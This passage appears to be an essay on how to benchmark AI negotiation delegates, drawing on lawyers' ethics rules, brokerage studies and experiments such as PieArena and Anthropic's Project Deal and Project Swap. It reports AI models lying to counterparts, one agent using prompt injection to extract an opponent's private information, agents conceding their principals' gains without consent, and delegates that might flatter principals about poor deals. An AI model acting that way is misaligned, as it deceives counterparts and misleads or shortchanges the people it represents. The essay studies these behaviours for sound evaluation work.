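Past cooperation can even make lawyers more aggressive. Uribe, Sytch and Kim (2019), in *When Friends Become Foes*, studied 21,757 lawyers in 4,913 intellectual property lawsuits. Lawyers who faced someone they had once worked with on the same side of another case tended to be less cooperative in court, apparently to prove their loyalty to clients who might doubt it. These cases were longer and more contentious, and share prices suggested that the clients lost money as a result. The study was observational, so these cases may have differed from the others in other ways. But it suggests that Gilson and Mnookin's mechanism depends on clients wanting a cooperative lawyer, and a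 company suing its fiercest competitor may not want one.

### Three ways to correct the standard

The evaluator can look at deals that experts made on their own account, such as a broker's sales of her own machines. These deals involve real money, and the broker is also the seller, so no commission can make their interests differ. But brokers may own better machines than their clients or be able to wait longer for a sale. They also know exactly what they want, whereas a representative has to find out from her client. Sales for relatives avoid some of these problems, but they are rare, and the relatives may have had good advice when they bought their machines.

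Paying test experts according to the principal's surplus gives the evaluator more control over their incentives. A broker who earns 10% of the price gets $550 for selling the machine at $5,500, even though the dealer would have paid $6,000. If she instead earns a share of the amount above $6,000, she has no reason to make that deal. The size of the share still matters, because raising the price from $8,000 to $8,500 earns her $50 whether she gets 10% of the surplus or 10% of the price. To give her the same incentive as the principal, the evaluator would have to let her keep the whole surplus, which could be $2,000 or more per sale. A smaller share may be enough in a short test, where holding out takes ten more minutes of haggling rather than three more weeks of work.

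Even paying the broker the full surplus doesn't make her behave exactly like a loyal representative. With her own money at stake, she may prefer a certain $8,000 to an even chance of $7,000 or $9,600, although the gamble is worth $8,300 on average and a firm selling hundreds of machines should take it. After twenty years of working for commission, she may also be in the habit of settling early, and an afternoon of better pay won't necessarily change that.

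If the evaluator has only records of past deals, she can estimate the distortion and add it back. This is cheap, and it is only as good as the estimate. Here is what the various figures do to a house that an agent sold for $400,000:

| Source of the estimate | Premium on agents' own houses | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Atlanta | not distinguishable from zero | $400,000 |
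| *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* | 1.6% | $406,400 |
| Liu and colleagues, Phoenix | 1.7% | $406,800 |
| Levitt and Syverson | 3.7% | $414,800 |
| Rutherford and colleagues | 4.5% | $418,000 |

A delegate that sells the house for $410,000 does better than the loyal expert under the Phoenix estimate but worse under Levitt and Syverson's. A small percentage of the price can also be a large percentage of the surplus. If the owner's reservation value is $380,000, the agent's $400,000 sale gave her a surplus of $20,000. Adding 3.7% to the price raises that surplus to $34,800, an increase of 74%. If waiting another 9.5 days costs the owner money, that cost should be subtracted from the gain.

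None of these estimates covers equipment brokers, who work for different commissions and know different things about their clients. For the machine, paying brokers on the surplus is the best of the three methods because it tests the relevant people on the relevant task. For houses, which have plenty of sales records, an evaluator could report the full range of corrected prices and whether the delegate's rank depends on which price is used.

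### Delegates that learn from commission deals

If a developer trains a delegate on records of real estate agents' negotiations, it will learn to accept offers at roughly the point where agents do, and to tell clients that a mediocre offer is strong. It will settle early even though it earns no commission and has no showings to arrange. A delegate trained on the work of hourly lawyers might instead learn to prolong negotiations.

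Adding 3.7% to the recorded prices won't fix this, because it changes the final price in a transcript but not the concessions or advice that led to it. The developer would need better examples, such as negotiations by experts she paid on the surplus, or she could train the delegate directly on how much it gains for the principal. She should also be careful with the records of buyers' agents, because an agent on a percentage commission earns slightly more when the client overpays.

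Scoring can cause the same problem. If a benchmark rewards a delegate for making the same choices as professionals, turning down a $400,000 offer that an agent would have accepted counts as a mistake, even when the next offer is $410,000. If it compares prices and uses the agents' average as the pass mark, the delegate can pass with a price $14,800 below what a loyal agent would get, as implied by Levitt and Syverson's estimate. A developer who stops improving the delegate at that point has built in the effects of the agents' conflict of interest, even though the delegate has no such conflict itself.

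### The operator's interests

A delegate may also have a conflict of interest because of its operator, the company that runs it. An operator that charges for each completed deal earns money even from deals the principal should refuse. One that charges by usage gains from long negotiations, as an hourly lawyer does. One that charges a flat subscription gains nothing from a better price and pays for the computing in every extra round, although that usually costs far less than extra weeks of a human agent's work.

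Payments from the other side are more worrying. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, examined 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts, where each listing included a commission for the buyer's agent. Houses with lower commissions were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to sell. Barwick and colleagues attribute this to buyers' agents steering clients away from these houses, rather than to differences between sellers or less effort by the sellers' own agents. An online marketplace that collects fees from sellers and offers buyers a free delegate would have much the same conflict of interest.

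A delegate can become disloyal without anyone at the company intending it. If the operator tries several versions and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue, that version may favour high-fee sellers.

Prices alone may not expose this, because a buyer can get a good price on one house and never hear about a better one. An evaluator can test for it by running the same purchase many times and changing only which seller pays the operator. If the delegate recommends a seller more often when that seller pays, the difference in the buyer's average surplus is an estimate of what the conflict costs the buyer. The test covers only the conflicts the evaluator has thought of, so the evaluator also needs to know where the operator's income comes from. Agency costs should be removed from the expert's results to find out what a loyal expert would get, but left in the delegate's, because a principal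 who uses the delegate will bear them.

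## Setting the rules of conduct for an ideal advocate

Even after removing the commission from a broker's results, we still have to decide what she may do for her client, such as whether she may invent the rival bidder at $7,900. Lawyers have argued about such questions for two centuries and written down many of their answers, so their rules are a good place to start.

### From Brougham's speech to the Model Rules

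In 1820 the British government asked Parliament to dissolve George IV's marriage to Queen Caroline and take away her title because of her alleged adultery. Her lawyer, Henry Brougham, told the House of Lords that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world, and that person is his client", and must save that client whatever the harm to others, even if he throws his country into confusion. Decades later Brougham explained that this classic statement of an advocate's duty had been a threat to the king rather than a considered opinion. The threat concerned George's secret earlier marriage to a Catholic, for which he could have lost the throne.

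The American Bar Association (ABA), the main professional body for US lawyers, adopted a milder version. In its 1908 canons, it called for "warm zeal" on the client's behalf within the law and rejected the idea that a lawyer must do whatever it takes to win. In its 1969 code, it still told lawyers to represent clients zealously within the bounds of the law. In 1983 the ABA replaced the code with the Model Rules, which most states have since adopted with changes. Rule 1.3 requires reasonable diligence and promptness, and zeal now appears only in a comment to that rule and in the preamble. Under the comment, a lawyer need not press for every advantage. The preamble also distinguishes advocates, who zealously assert the client's position, from negotiators, who seek a result that is good for the client and consistent with honest dealing.

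A lawyer can therefore follow every rule and still get her client a worse deal than she could have. Her duties to the client set a minimum standard, which negligence law enforces if the client sues. The limits on what she may do determine the highest score an ideal advocate could reach.

### What a lawyer owes the client and the other side

Suppose the owner of the machine has a lawyer negotiate the sale. Under Rule 1.2, the client decides whether to settle. Under Rule 1.4, the lawyer must promptly pass on the buyer's offer, unless the client has already told him what to accept or refuse. Rule 2.1 requires candid advice, even if that means telling her she is asking too much. These duties apply to an AI delegate with little change. Advance instructions matter more, though, because a delegate that asks her about every counteroffer saves her very little work.

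Under Rule 4.1, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to the buyer. *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (The Law for Lawyers Today, 2024) explains that the lawyer must also disclose a material fact if silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule forbids disclosure. Otherwise, the lawyer has no general duty to volunteer facts.

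A comment to the rule allows some bluffing. By convention, estimates of price or value and statements about what a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer whose client would take $6,000 may therefore tell the buyer that the client won't accept less than $8,000.

The ABA's ethics committee defended this allowance in 2006, in an opinion that Resolution Systems Institute's *Formal Opinion 06-439* summarises. In one of the committee's examples, a plaintiff who would take $150 may insist on $200. An employer's lawyer, however, may not tell a union that a benefit will cost $100 per employee when he knows it will cost $20. The committee reasoned that negotiators ordinarily rely on the other side's cost figures but not on its claims about what it would accept.

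State bars have punished lawyers for lying about insurance limits and for settling a case without revealing that the client had died, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. According to *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, from the legal training organisation PLI, a lawyer negotiating for a company that licenses out its technology may not misrepresent the size of an offer. By the same reasoning, a lawyer selling the machine could not invent the bidder at $7,900. PLI also says that a lawyer may bluff about the client's limit to a private mediator, but not to a judge who is mediating the settlement.

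Applied to the machine, the rules give roughly this list:

| Move | Under the Model Rules |
|---|---|
| Passing on the buyer's offer | Required, unless the owner has given instructions in advance |
| Telling her frankly that she is asking too much | Required |
| Keeping her lowest price secret | Required, unless she agrees to reveal it |
| Saying she won't take less than $8,000 | Permitted |
| Exaggerating how easily she could find another buyer | Usually permitted |
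| Not mentioning a fault | Permitted, unless silence would assist a fraud |
| Saying the dealer offered $7,500 | Forbidden |
| Inventing a bidder at $7,900 | Forbidden |

Practising lawyers don't always know where these lines are. Todd, writing for the District of Columbia Bar, cites data showing that many respondents failed to identify a material fact in a negotiation or to recognise that an omission can be a misrepresentation. The rules also vary by state. The comments to a Texas rule against dishonesty contain no exception for negotiation, although the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020* (2020) reports that most experts accept bluffing about what a client would pay. An evaluator who tells her test brokers to "behave as a lawyer would" will get different conduct from different brokers, so she should give them a written list of rules instead.

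### How much zeal is ideal

A list of permitted moves doesn't settle whether an ideal advocate would use all of them. The State Bar of Arizona describes two camps. One thinks deception is inherent in negotiation and that a zealous advocate should use every lawful opportunity. The other wants lawyers to balance their lack of candour against their personal ethics.

Suppose the buyer is a farmer who has misjudged the market. He would pay $9,600 for the machine, although similar ones sell for $7,500 in the next county. Nobody has lied to him. Should the advocate take his $9,600?

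Charles Fried's *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976) supports taking it. Fried compares a lawyer to a friend with a limited purpose, who may favour a client just as people may favour their friends over strangers who need help more. He does not excuse a lawyer's personal wrongs, such as lying, so the advocate could take the $9,600 but could not tell the farmer that the neighbours are asking $10,000. Critics answered that friends don't charge by the hour, and that a good friend might tell the owner not to be greedy. The best reply is that Fried's case doesn't depend on affection. A person facing a complicated system needs somebody on her side, and she loses that if her adviser weighs everybody's interests equally.

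David Luban, in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), objects that a role excuses harm only as far as the institution behind it is justified. He finds the excuse strong for a defence lawyer protecting an accused person from the state, and much weaker in disputes between private parties. It looks weaker still in the machine sale, which has no judge and may have no lawyer on the farmer's side. A defender of zealous advocacy can reply that the farmer, unlike a defendant in court, can walk away, but that helps him little if he doesn't know what such machines cost.

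William Simon goes further and would have lawyers do whatever seems most likely to promote justice in the circumstances. His advocate might tell the farmer to get another quote. One objection is that a client wouldn't know in advance what service she was buying, because two conscientious lawyers could treat the same farmer differently. Simon answers that judges also apply broad standards to particular facts, and we don't usually call their decisions arbitrary.

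Tim Dare separates "mere zeal", which secures what the client has a legal right to, from "hyper-zeal", which pursues every advantage a lawyer can extract from the law. If the buyer's lawyer accidentally leaves an agreed clause out of the contract, a hyper-zealous lawyer keeps quiet, though an ABA committee concluded in 1986 that the lawyer should point out the mistake. The distinction is less helpful on price, since the owner has no legal right to either $9,600 or $8,000. Dare could reply that the owner has a right to refuse any offer, so holding out for more is mere zeal.

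Brad Wendel argues in *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010) that law allows people who disagree about justice to live together. He concludes that lawyers should give clients what the law entitles them to, without twisting the law for them or overriding it with their own morals. Wendel would accept the sale at $9,600 if the law allows it. But law can be unjust, and it leaves most of bargaining unregulated. Wendel can answer that the lawyer's private view of a fair price has no more authority over the owner than the owner's view has over the lawyer.

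A 1980 draft of the Model Rules would have required lawyers to be fair to the other side in negotiations. James White argued in *Machiavelli and the Bar* (1980) that misleading the opponent about one's position is essential to negotiating, much as it is in poker. He added that because lawyers negotiate in private, a strict rule would mainly handicap those honest enough to obey it. The ABA dropped the fairness requirement. In 1984, Carrie Menkel-Meadow challenged White's whole approach, arguing that negotiators who treat every dispute as a fight over a fixed sum miss solutions that would meet both sides' needs. The job candidate who hides that she could start in June may lose a deal that would make both her and the firm better off. White's best reply would be that somebody still has to divide the gain, and a candidate who reveals too much may end up with little of it. Menkel-Meadow's advice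 is valuable for the job offer, but White's argument is stronger for the sale of the machine, where price is the only issue and her advice offers the seller little help.

Simon's approach has a practical drawback for a benchmark, because the evaluator would have to judge whether each sale is just before calculating what an ideal advocate would earn. A fixed list is easier to apply, and she can add an exception for buyers like the farmer, though this convenience doesn't prove Simon wrong.

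### How the list changes the highest score

Suppose the buyer asks for the owner's lowest price and then makes one final offer. As before, the most he would pay is equally likely to be anything from $6,000 to $10,000, and the dealer will pay $6,000 if the sale falls through. If the delegate names a lowest price, the buyer believes it and offers that amount if it is within his limit. If the delegate declines to answer, he offers $7,000, or leaves if that is above his limit. The machine has a hidden fault that would cost the buyer $1,000 to repair, and the dealer's $6,000 already reflects it. The delegate discloses the fault only if the list requires it.

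| Rule for the delegate | Best price to aim for | Buyers who pay it | Highest average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must reveal the lowest price truthfully | $6,000 | 100% | $0 |
| It may decline to answer, but not bluff | $7,000 | 75% | $750 |
| It may bluff about the lowest price | $8,000 | 50% | $1,000 |
| It may bluff, but must disclose the fault | $7,500 | 37.5% | $563 |
| It may bluff and invent an overhaul that adds $1,000 to what buyers would pay | $8,500 | 62.5% | $1,563 |

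The $1,000 in the third row comes from half the buyers paying $2,000 more than the dealer would. Disclosing the fault lowers every buyer's limit by $1,000, and inventing the overhaul raises it by the same amount.

A delegate that keeps quiet about the lowest price, never bluffs and averages $750 gets a perfect score under the second rule. The same conduct scores 75% if the evaluator allows bluffing and 48% if she uses the liar's ceiling. If a delegate averages $1,000 over thousands of sales when the list forbids bluffing, its score of 133% most likely means that it broke the rules or that the evaluator misjudged the buyers.

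The example assumes that buyers believe what they hear, which is awkward for the ABA committee's defence of bluffing. A false claim about the lowest price earns the owner money only if at least some buyers rely on it. If none do, forbidding such claims would cost her nothing.

### What lying earned in PieArena

Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence of how much lying helps in negotiations between AI models. They had a language model judge transcripts for deception without telling it which models were negotiating, and checked its judgements against those of other models and of people. The table gives the lie rates of eight of the 13 models and their places in the overall ranking by negotiating skill, both measured without the planning software.

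| Model | Lie rate | Place among 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.2% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 3 |
| Grok 3 | 16.1% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.8% | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.9% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7% | 11 |

Lying more than the opponent was associated with a larger share of the surplus, by an estimated 3.23 percentage points for each unit of difference in lie rates. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 1.9 points, so a standard deviation is about 0.6 of a unit. Because the spread is that wide, a unit is probably the difference between lying and not lying in a single negotiation. For the machine, where the total surplus is $3,600, 3.23 points would be worth about $116.

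The lies may not have caused even that small gain, because models that push harder on price may also lie more. Nor did lying guarantee a high place. Gemini 3 Pro lied most of the eight and came seventh. When Zhu and colleagues added the planning software, Claude Opus 4.5's lie rate fell to 19.1% and it moved up to sixth, while GPT-4.1's rose to 45.7% and it slipped to tenth. (These are small moves among closely matched models, all of which had the software.)

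Several models lied much more when price was the only issue. The rate for o4-mini-high rose from 6.4% in negotiations over several issues to 46.8% in haggling over a price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 23.3% to 50.4% and still finished second to last in the haggling. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators with only a price to discuss fall back on claims that nobody can check, such as costs, urgency and quotes from elsewhere. Under the Model Rules, an invented quote is a violation but some talk of urgency is only puffing, so an evaluator who penalises delegates for lying would first have to separate violations from puffing.

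The researchers also had a model judge each negotiator's reputation. Negotiators with a better reputation than their opponent tended to get a smaller share of the surplus, though the gap between the best and worst average reputation scores corresponds to only about 2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had one of the two best reputations despite its 33.9% lie rate. If real counterparts judge as this model did, a delegate can lie often without damaging its reputation, and the reputation mechanism that Gilson and Mnookin describe for lawyers would do little to keep delegates honest.

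### Which permissions should pass to a machine

A delegate needs to be allowed to keep secrets, as a lawyer is. In the example, the owner gets no surplus if her delegate has to reveal her lowest price, and the buyer has no claim to that information.

An ideal advocate should arguably be allowed to bluff because its counterparts will. A developer that forbids bluffing gets its customers worse deals because of its own scruples, perhaps without telling them. But lawyers' permission to bluff depends on a convention that negotiators know, and someone buying a used car from a chatbot may not know it. He may assume the software is reporting a price limit that its owner typed in.

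Scale also matters. If the lie rate is a share of negotiations, a delegate that lied at Grok 4's rate of 11.3%, the lowest in the table, would lie in about 113,000 of every million negotiations. Buyers would eventually stop believing such delegates, even when one was telling the truth about a rival bid.

White's worry about enforcement also applies less to machines. A bar association can't listen in on every private negotiation, but the company running a delegate can keep the transcript and the owner's instructions, and could automatically compare them to detect false statements about the owner's limit. A strict rule would then no longer favour those who ignore it, as long as somebody checks the delegates on both sides.

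On balance, a delegate dealing with ordinary consumers should be allowed to stay silent about its principal's limits but not to lie about them. The case for banning such lies is weaker between two companies that both know negotiators may misstate their limits, because neither is likely to take a stated limit at face value.

Some machine tactics have no real equivalent in the lawyers' rules. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports on more than 180,000 negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents. One agent tried to get private information out of its opponent by prompt injection, which means writing a message so that the other model treats part of it as an instruction. The ABA never had to forbid lawyers from doing this to each other, but an evaluator's list should forbid it for delegates. Otherwise, the highest score will include whatever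 a delegate can gain by hijacking its opponent.

New tactics of this kind are a reason to prefer judgement to fixed rules. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic accepts that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but warns that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. Judgement is also risky, because a model with an odd idea of fairness affects everybody who uses it, whereas a lawyer with the same idea affects only her own clients.

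### What developers have asked and published

Anthropic has asked lawyers similar questions, according to an October 2026 report in the *Financial Times*. Colliander cites people familiar with the matter who said the company had consulted law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. They said it had considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. They also said it was weighing how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious the agent should be of other AI agents without becoming "paranoid". *未来买东西不用自己砍价？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes the project as work on negotiation norms for models that deal with each other. Anthropic declined to comment.

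With a signed document, an evaluator would know which moves the owner had approved before the talks began. But the document couldn't make fraud acceptable, because the buyer hasn't signed it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) already covers part of this. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It need not follow instructions from the other side's AI agent, and may treat that agent with suspicion if it turns hostile. The document's general standard of honesty is stricter than Rule 4.1 and rules out even white lies, but it covers only sincere assertions. This raises the same question that the lawyers' convention is meant to settle, which is whether "she won't take less than $8,000" is a sincere assertion. The most Claude could earn in the example is $750 a sale if it is, and $1,000 if it isn't.

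Being considerate can also conflict with loyalty. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees had Claude agents trade books for them. Colliander reports that 201 people took part, and that half the agents were told to be ruthless while the other half were told to help everyone, not only their own principal, get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and switching from the cheaper Haiku model to Opus brought a gain six times as large. That suggests gentler conduct may lose a principal little, at least when the stakes are as low as a book to read over the summer. But 凤凰网 reports that some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their own principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. A lawyer could not give away a client's gains without the client's consent, and an evaluator should count doing so against a delegate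 unless the principal agreed.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its 2025 version gives no authority to instructions in outside content, so a buyer can't give orders to the seller's delegate. Its rule against lying is mainly about not misleading the user, so it protects the buyer less explicitly than Anthropic's wording does.

If an evaluator holds each delegate to its own developer's rules, the delegate with looser rules is measured against a higher maximum, so their percentages aren't comparable. She should apply the same rules to both. If those rules permit bluffing, a Claude delegate that refuses to bluff can get at most 75% in the example, and she should attribute the missing 25% in her report to its developer's rules rather than to poor bargaining.

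## Giving the ideal advocate the principal's interests

Besides the rules of conduct for bargaining, the ideal advocate has to know what her client wants, and clients often explain that badly. Suppose the owner of the machine tells her delegate, "Get the best price you can. A dealer will pay $6,000." She doesn't mention that new equipment arrives on Friday, or that storing the old machine after that would cost her $900. The buyer offers $8,000 if he can collect the machine on Thursday, or $8,500 if he can collect it in two weeks. The delegate takes the $8,500. After paying for storage, the owner has $7,600, which is $400 less than the other offer.

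An evaluator who knows only that the owner lost $400 can't tell whether the developer should improve the delegate's bargaining or the questions it asks, because the delegate may have bargained perfectly.

### Running the negotiation twice

The evaluator can run the same negotiation twice. The first time, the delegate has only what the principal told it. The second time, it also has a full statement of her interests, including her deadline, how a delay would affect her and which terms she would trade for a higher price. The evaluator then compares both results with the best result achievable by someone who has the full statement. The difference between the two results is what the principal lost because the delegate didn't know what she wanted. The difference between the second result and the best achievable one is what she lost through poor bargaining.

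The full statement covers only the principal's side. If it included the most the buyer would pay, the second run would no longer test bargaining under ordinary conditions.

The evaluator has to score both runs on everything the principal cares about. If she looked only at the sale price, she would conclude that the delegate did better without knowing about Friday, because $8,500 is more than $8,000. She should also change only the information between the two runs. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of how information affects trade between AI agents, puts what each agent knows on a card and changes only the card, keeping the other instructions and the model's settings the same. She also needs to repeat each run many times, because a language model can bargain differently each time.

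The first gap can be misleading in two ways. A delegate that never discusses collection dates gains nothing from knowing about the Friday deadline, so its two results will be the same even if its interview was terrible. The evaluator can check for this by giving both sets of information to a stronger bargainer. The gap can also be negative. A delegate that knows about the deadline may reveal it, and the buyer may then wait until Thursday evening and offer $6,500. The delegate does worse with more information because it bargains badly, since a competent representative would have kept the deadline to herself.

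### What the delegate should have found out

The evaluator has to decide how much the full statement should contain. Here are some facts about the owner of the machine:

| Fact | How the delegate could learn it |
|---|---|
| The dealer will pay $6,000 | She volunteered it |
| New equipment arrives on Friday | By asking whether she has a deadline |
| She won't sell to her main competitor | By asking whether she would refuse any buyer |
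| A large order next month will make her wish she had kept the machine | It couldn't, because she doesn't know it yet |

Judging the delegate only on what the owner volunteered is too lenient, because a delegate that asks fewer questions then has less to achieve. One that asks nothing can get a perfect score while selling to the owner's competitor. A lawyer has a duty to consult the client, so could not use the client's silence as an excuse.

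An all-knowing observer would tell the owner to keep the machine. That helps her understand how the sale turned out, but it doesn't show that the delegate did badly, because nobody had placed the order at the time of the sale.

A fair benchmark therefore assumes the ideal advocate knows what a competent interview would have revealed. The evaluator can make "competent" more definite by having several experienced brokers interview the same owner for the same length of time. If most of them learn about the Friday delivery, the delegate should have learned about it too, but if only one does, through a chance remark, the delegate is harder to blame for missing it.

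The length of the interview should depend on what is at stake. An hour of the owner's time is worth more than a $12 lamp but very little compared with a house. The benchmark should penalize delegates for the time they take from the owner, because otherwise it will rank highest a delegate that never stops asking questions.

People also don't always know what they want, and may give a different answer next week. The evaluator can check this by asking the owner to choose between the same pairs of deals on two occasions. If her choices match only 85% of the time, a delegate that predicts 80% of them has little room for improvement.

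The all-knowing version can still help a developer who wants to test bargaining alone, since a poor interview can't explain a bad result when the delegate has every relevant fact. But the evaluator should then add a run in which the delegate gets the information the brokers obtained. The difference between that run and the first one is the loss from poor questions. Any further improvement with the all-knowing statement comes from facts the delegate had no reasonable way to learn.

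Some questions arise only during the talks. The owner may not have considered payment in instalments until the buyer proposes it, so a delegate that can ask her has an advantage over one that must guess. But a user's presence also changes how an agent behaves in a negotiation, according to *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026). An evaluator who compares a delegate that can ask with one that can't should therefore include a version in which the principal is present but answers no questions.

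### Five minutes to learn someone's taste in books

Project Swap, a book exchange that Anthropic published in September 2026, shows how much a short interview can miss. Participants at six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books and haggled on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

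Participants also ranked ten books according to their interests, so that Anthropic could check how well each agent represented its participant. On average, an agent's own ranking put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as the participant's ranking, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is harder to say whether it is good by an interviewer's standards, and a useful check would be to give a bookseller the same five minutes. The percentage also gives every mistake the same weight. Confusing a reader's ninth choice with her tenth does little harm, because a sensible agent would try to avoid both, but confusing her first with her tenth could leave her with a book she doesn't want.

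Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their participants. When agents are wrong about what people want, trading well can make the outcome worse. Suppose one reader has a thriller, another has a biography, and each is happy with the book she has. If both agents have their readers' tastes backwards, they will quickly agree to a swap that leaves both readers worse off, while less skilled agents might fail to agree and leave each reader with the book she prefers.

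To separate the two problems in a whole market, an evaluator could find the best distribution of the books under the readers' true rankings and the best under the agents' mistaken ones, then judge both by the true rankings. The difference is how much worse off the mistakes would leave the readers, even if the agents traded perfectly.

However, the best distribution for the market is a different standard from the best result for one reader. The market's best distribution might give one reader her fourth choice so that two others can have their first. A loyal agent would try to get her a better book, and an evaluator should not mark the agent down for trying.

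After the live trading, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. It found that upgrading from Haiku to Opus mattered much more than telling agents to be ruthless.

Principals may still need to explain what they want, because the instructions that made so little difference covered only how selfishly to bargain, not which books the participants preferred. Some of the gain from Opus may also come from better inference rather than better bargaining, since a stronger model may infer more from the same five-minute chat. Giving both models the participants' actual rankings would show how much of Opus's lead remains when neither has to infer them.

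Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers also suggest certifying AI agents, much as brokers and financial advisers have to pass licensing exams, and testing whether an agent has understood its client. A simple test would be to ask the agent which of two deals its client would prefer. Before her delegate contacts the firm, the job candidate could ask it to pick between $97,000 with a September start and $98,000 with a June start. She would prefer September, because starting in June means cancelling a trip and costs her $2,000. If the delegate picks June, she can tell it about the trip before it agrees to a June start.

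### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

Asking principals whether they are happy would be much easier, but their answers may barely reflect a difference that is clear in the prices. This happened in Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026.

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. Once trading began, nobody could intervene or approve a deal, which Anthropic says is not how people should use such agents in the real world. In the run that determined who got what, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

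The two runs that mixed models gave Anthropic its comparison. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Opus also got better prices in both roles. Besides selling the same items for more than Haiku did, it paid $2.45 less when it was the buyer. (Agents chose their own trading partners, so part of the price advantage may come from finding better opportunities rather than from haggling. A principal would be glad of either.)

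Participants nevertheless rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Fairness is also the wrong measure of how well a delegate serves its principal. On Anthropic's scale, 1 means unfair to one party and 7 means unfair to the other, so the rating moves away from 4 both when a delegate wins an unusually good price for its principal and when it gives too much away.

Satisfaction is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but it didn't differ clearly between the models either. Opus users rated their deals only 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, which is not statistically significant. Among people who had both models, 17 preferred Opus and 11 preferred the other model, a difference that could also easily be luck.

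The sample was too small to prove that people can't tell a good delegate from a bad one. If the true proportion were 17 in 28, an evaluator would need about 170 such people for an 80% chance of a significant result. But prices in the same experiment did show a difference, and participants had an advantage over ordinary customers because Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs before they ranked them. Outside the experiment, the woman whose bike sold for $38 would not have learned that it could have sold for $65.

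Satisfaction is also easy to manipulate. A delegate can tell her that the buyer was tough and that $38 is an excellent price for a broken bike. If a developer trains the delegate to please customers, it may learn to make the sale sound better without getting a better price.

Satisfaction is more useful for finding out whether the delegate understood what the principal wanted. One participant's agent bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned. The deal could have looked good in a price comparison, but he could have told the evaluator at once that he didn't need a second snowboard. Better still, the interviewer could have asked what he already had.

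The interviews also affected prices. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. An asking price reflects partly what the seller wants and partly her guess about the market. If she asks too little for her bike because she doesn't know what similar bikes sell for, a competent advocate should tell her the price is too low before listing it.

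A better model may correct some of this without a better interview. When a participant was selling a lab-grown ruby, Haiku asked $40 and sold it for $35, while Opus asked $60 and got $65 after several buyers bid for it. A single item is weak evidence, but it shows why an evaluator should look at how a delegate uses the principal's answers as well as the questions it asks.

### When principals write the instructions themselves

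Many delegates don't interview the principal but follow written instructions, which some people write much better than others. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, tested how much this matters in negotiations over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal would create $4,000 of surplus for them to divide.

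Participants wrote a "strategic playbook" for an AI buyer and another for an AI seller. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their playbooks. Their agents then bargained with other participants' agents over several rounds. A participant's bonus depended on the average surplus her two agents won, so everyone had the same goal. Someone whose agents took half the surplus in both roles would have earned $2.

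If the agents had pursued that goal as well as they could, who wrote the instructions would hardly have mattered. But the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly with each other. The participants' characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation, while embeddings of the prompts, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, explained 63%. *Agentic Interactions* also reports that gender and personality helped predict the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people, even though the agents had no information about either trait.

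Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own goals. They also describe a "specification hazard", which arises because a principal can't write instructions for every contingency and can't see what the agent is pursuing in cases the instructions don't cover.

Anthropic acknowledges that these results are somewhat in tension with Project Deal, where aggressive instructions made no significant difference. This may be because Anthropic tested only one feature of the instructions, whereas Imas and colleagues looked at whole prompts. Anthropic also had Claude interview participants and used their answers to write the agents' prompts, which may have helped people who would have written bad prompts themselves. If so, a good interview would make delegates more equal as well as more accurate, but nobody has shown this by having the same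 people both write prompts and be interviewed.

The two projects also differ on how much the model matters. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, while Anthropic found that they mattered more than instructions. One possible explanation is that a detailed playbook leaves a stronger model fewer decisions to make. A buyer's agent told to open at $21,000 offers the seller three quarters of the surplus in its first bid, whichever model it uses.

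Such an order complicates the evaluator's two runs because it concerns tactics rather than interests. The buyer wants to pay as little as possible for the car, not $21,000, and she mistakenly thinks that a generous opening will help. The full statement should therefore give only her interests, which in this experiment were the same for every buyer. With identical statements, any remaining variation would come from the models' randomness or from differences between sellers.

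A delegate that follows the client's order without comment deserves some of the blame for the result. An ideal advocate would warn her that a $21,000 opening is too high and suggest a lower one. If she insisted, the advocate would have to follow her instructions, and the evaluator should treat the loss as her choice.

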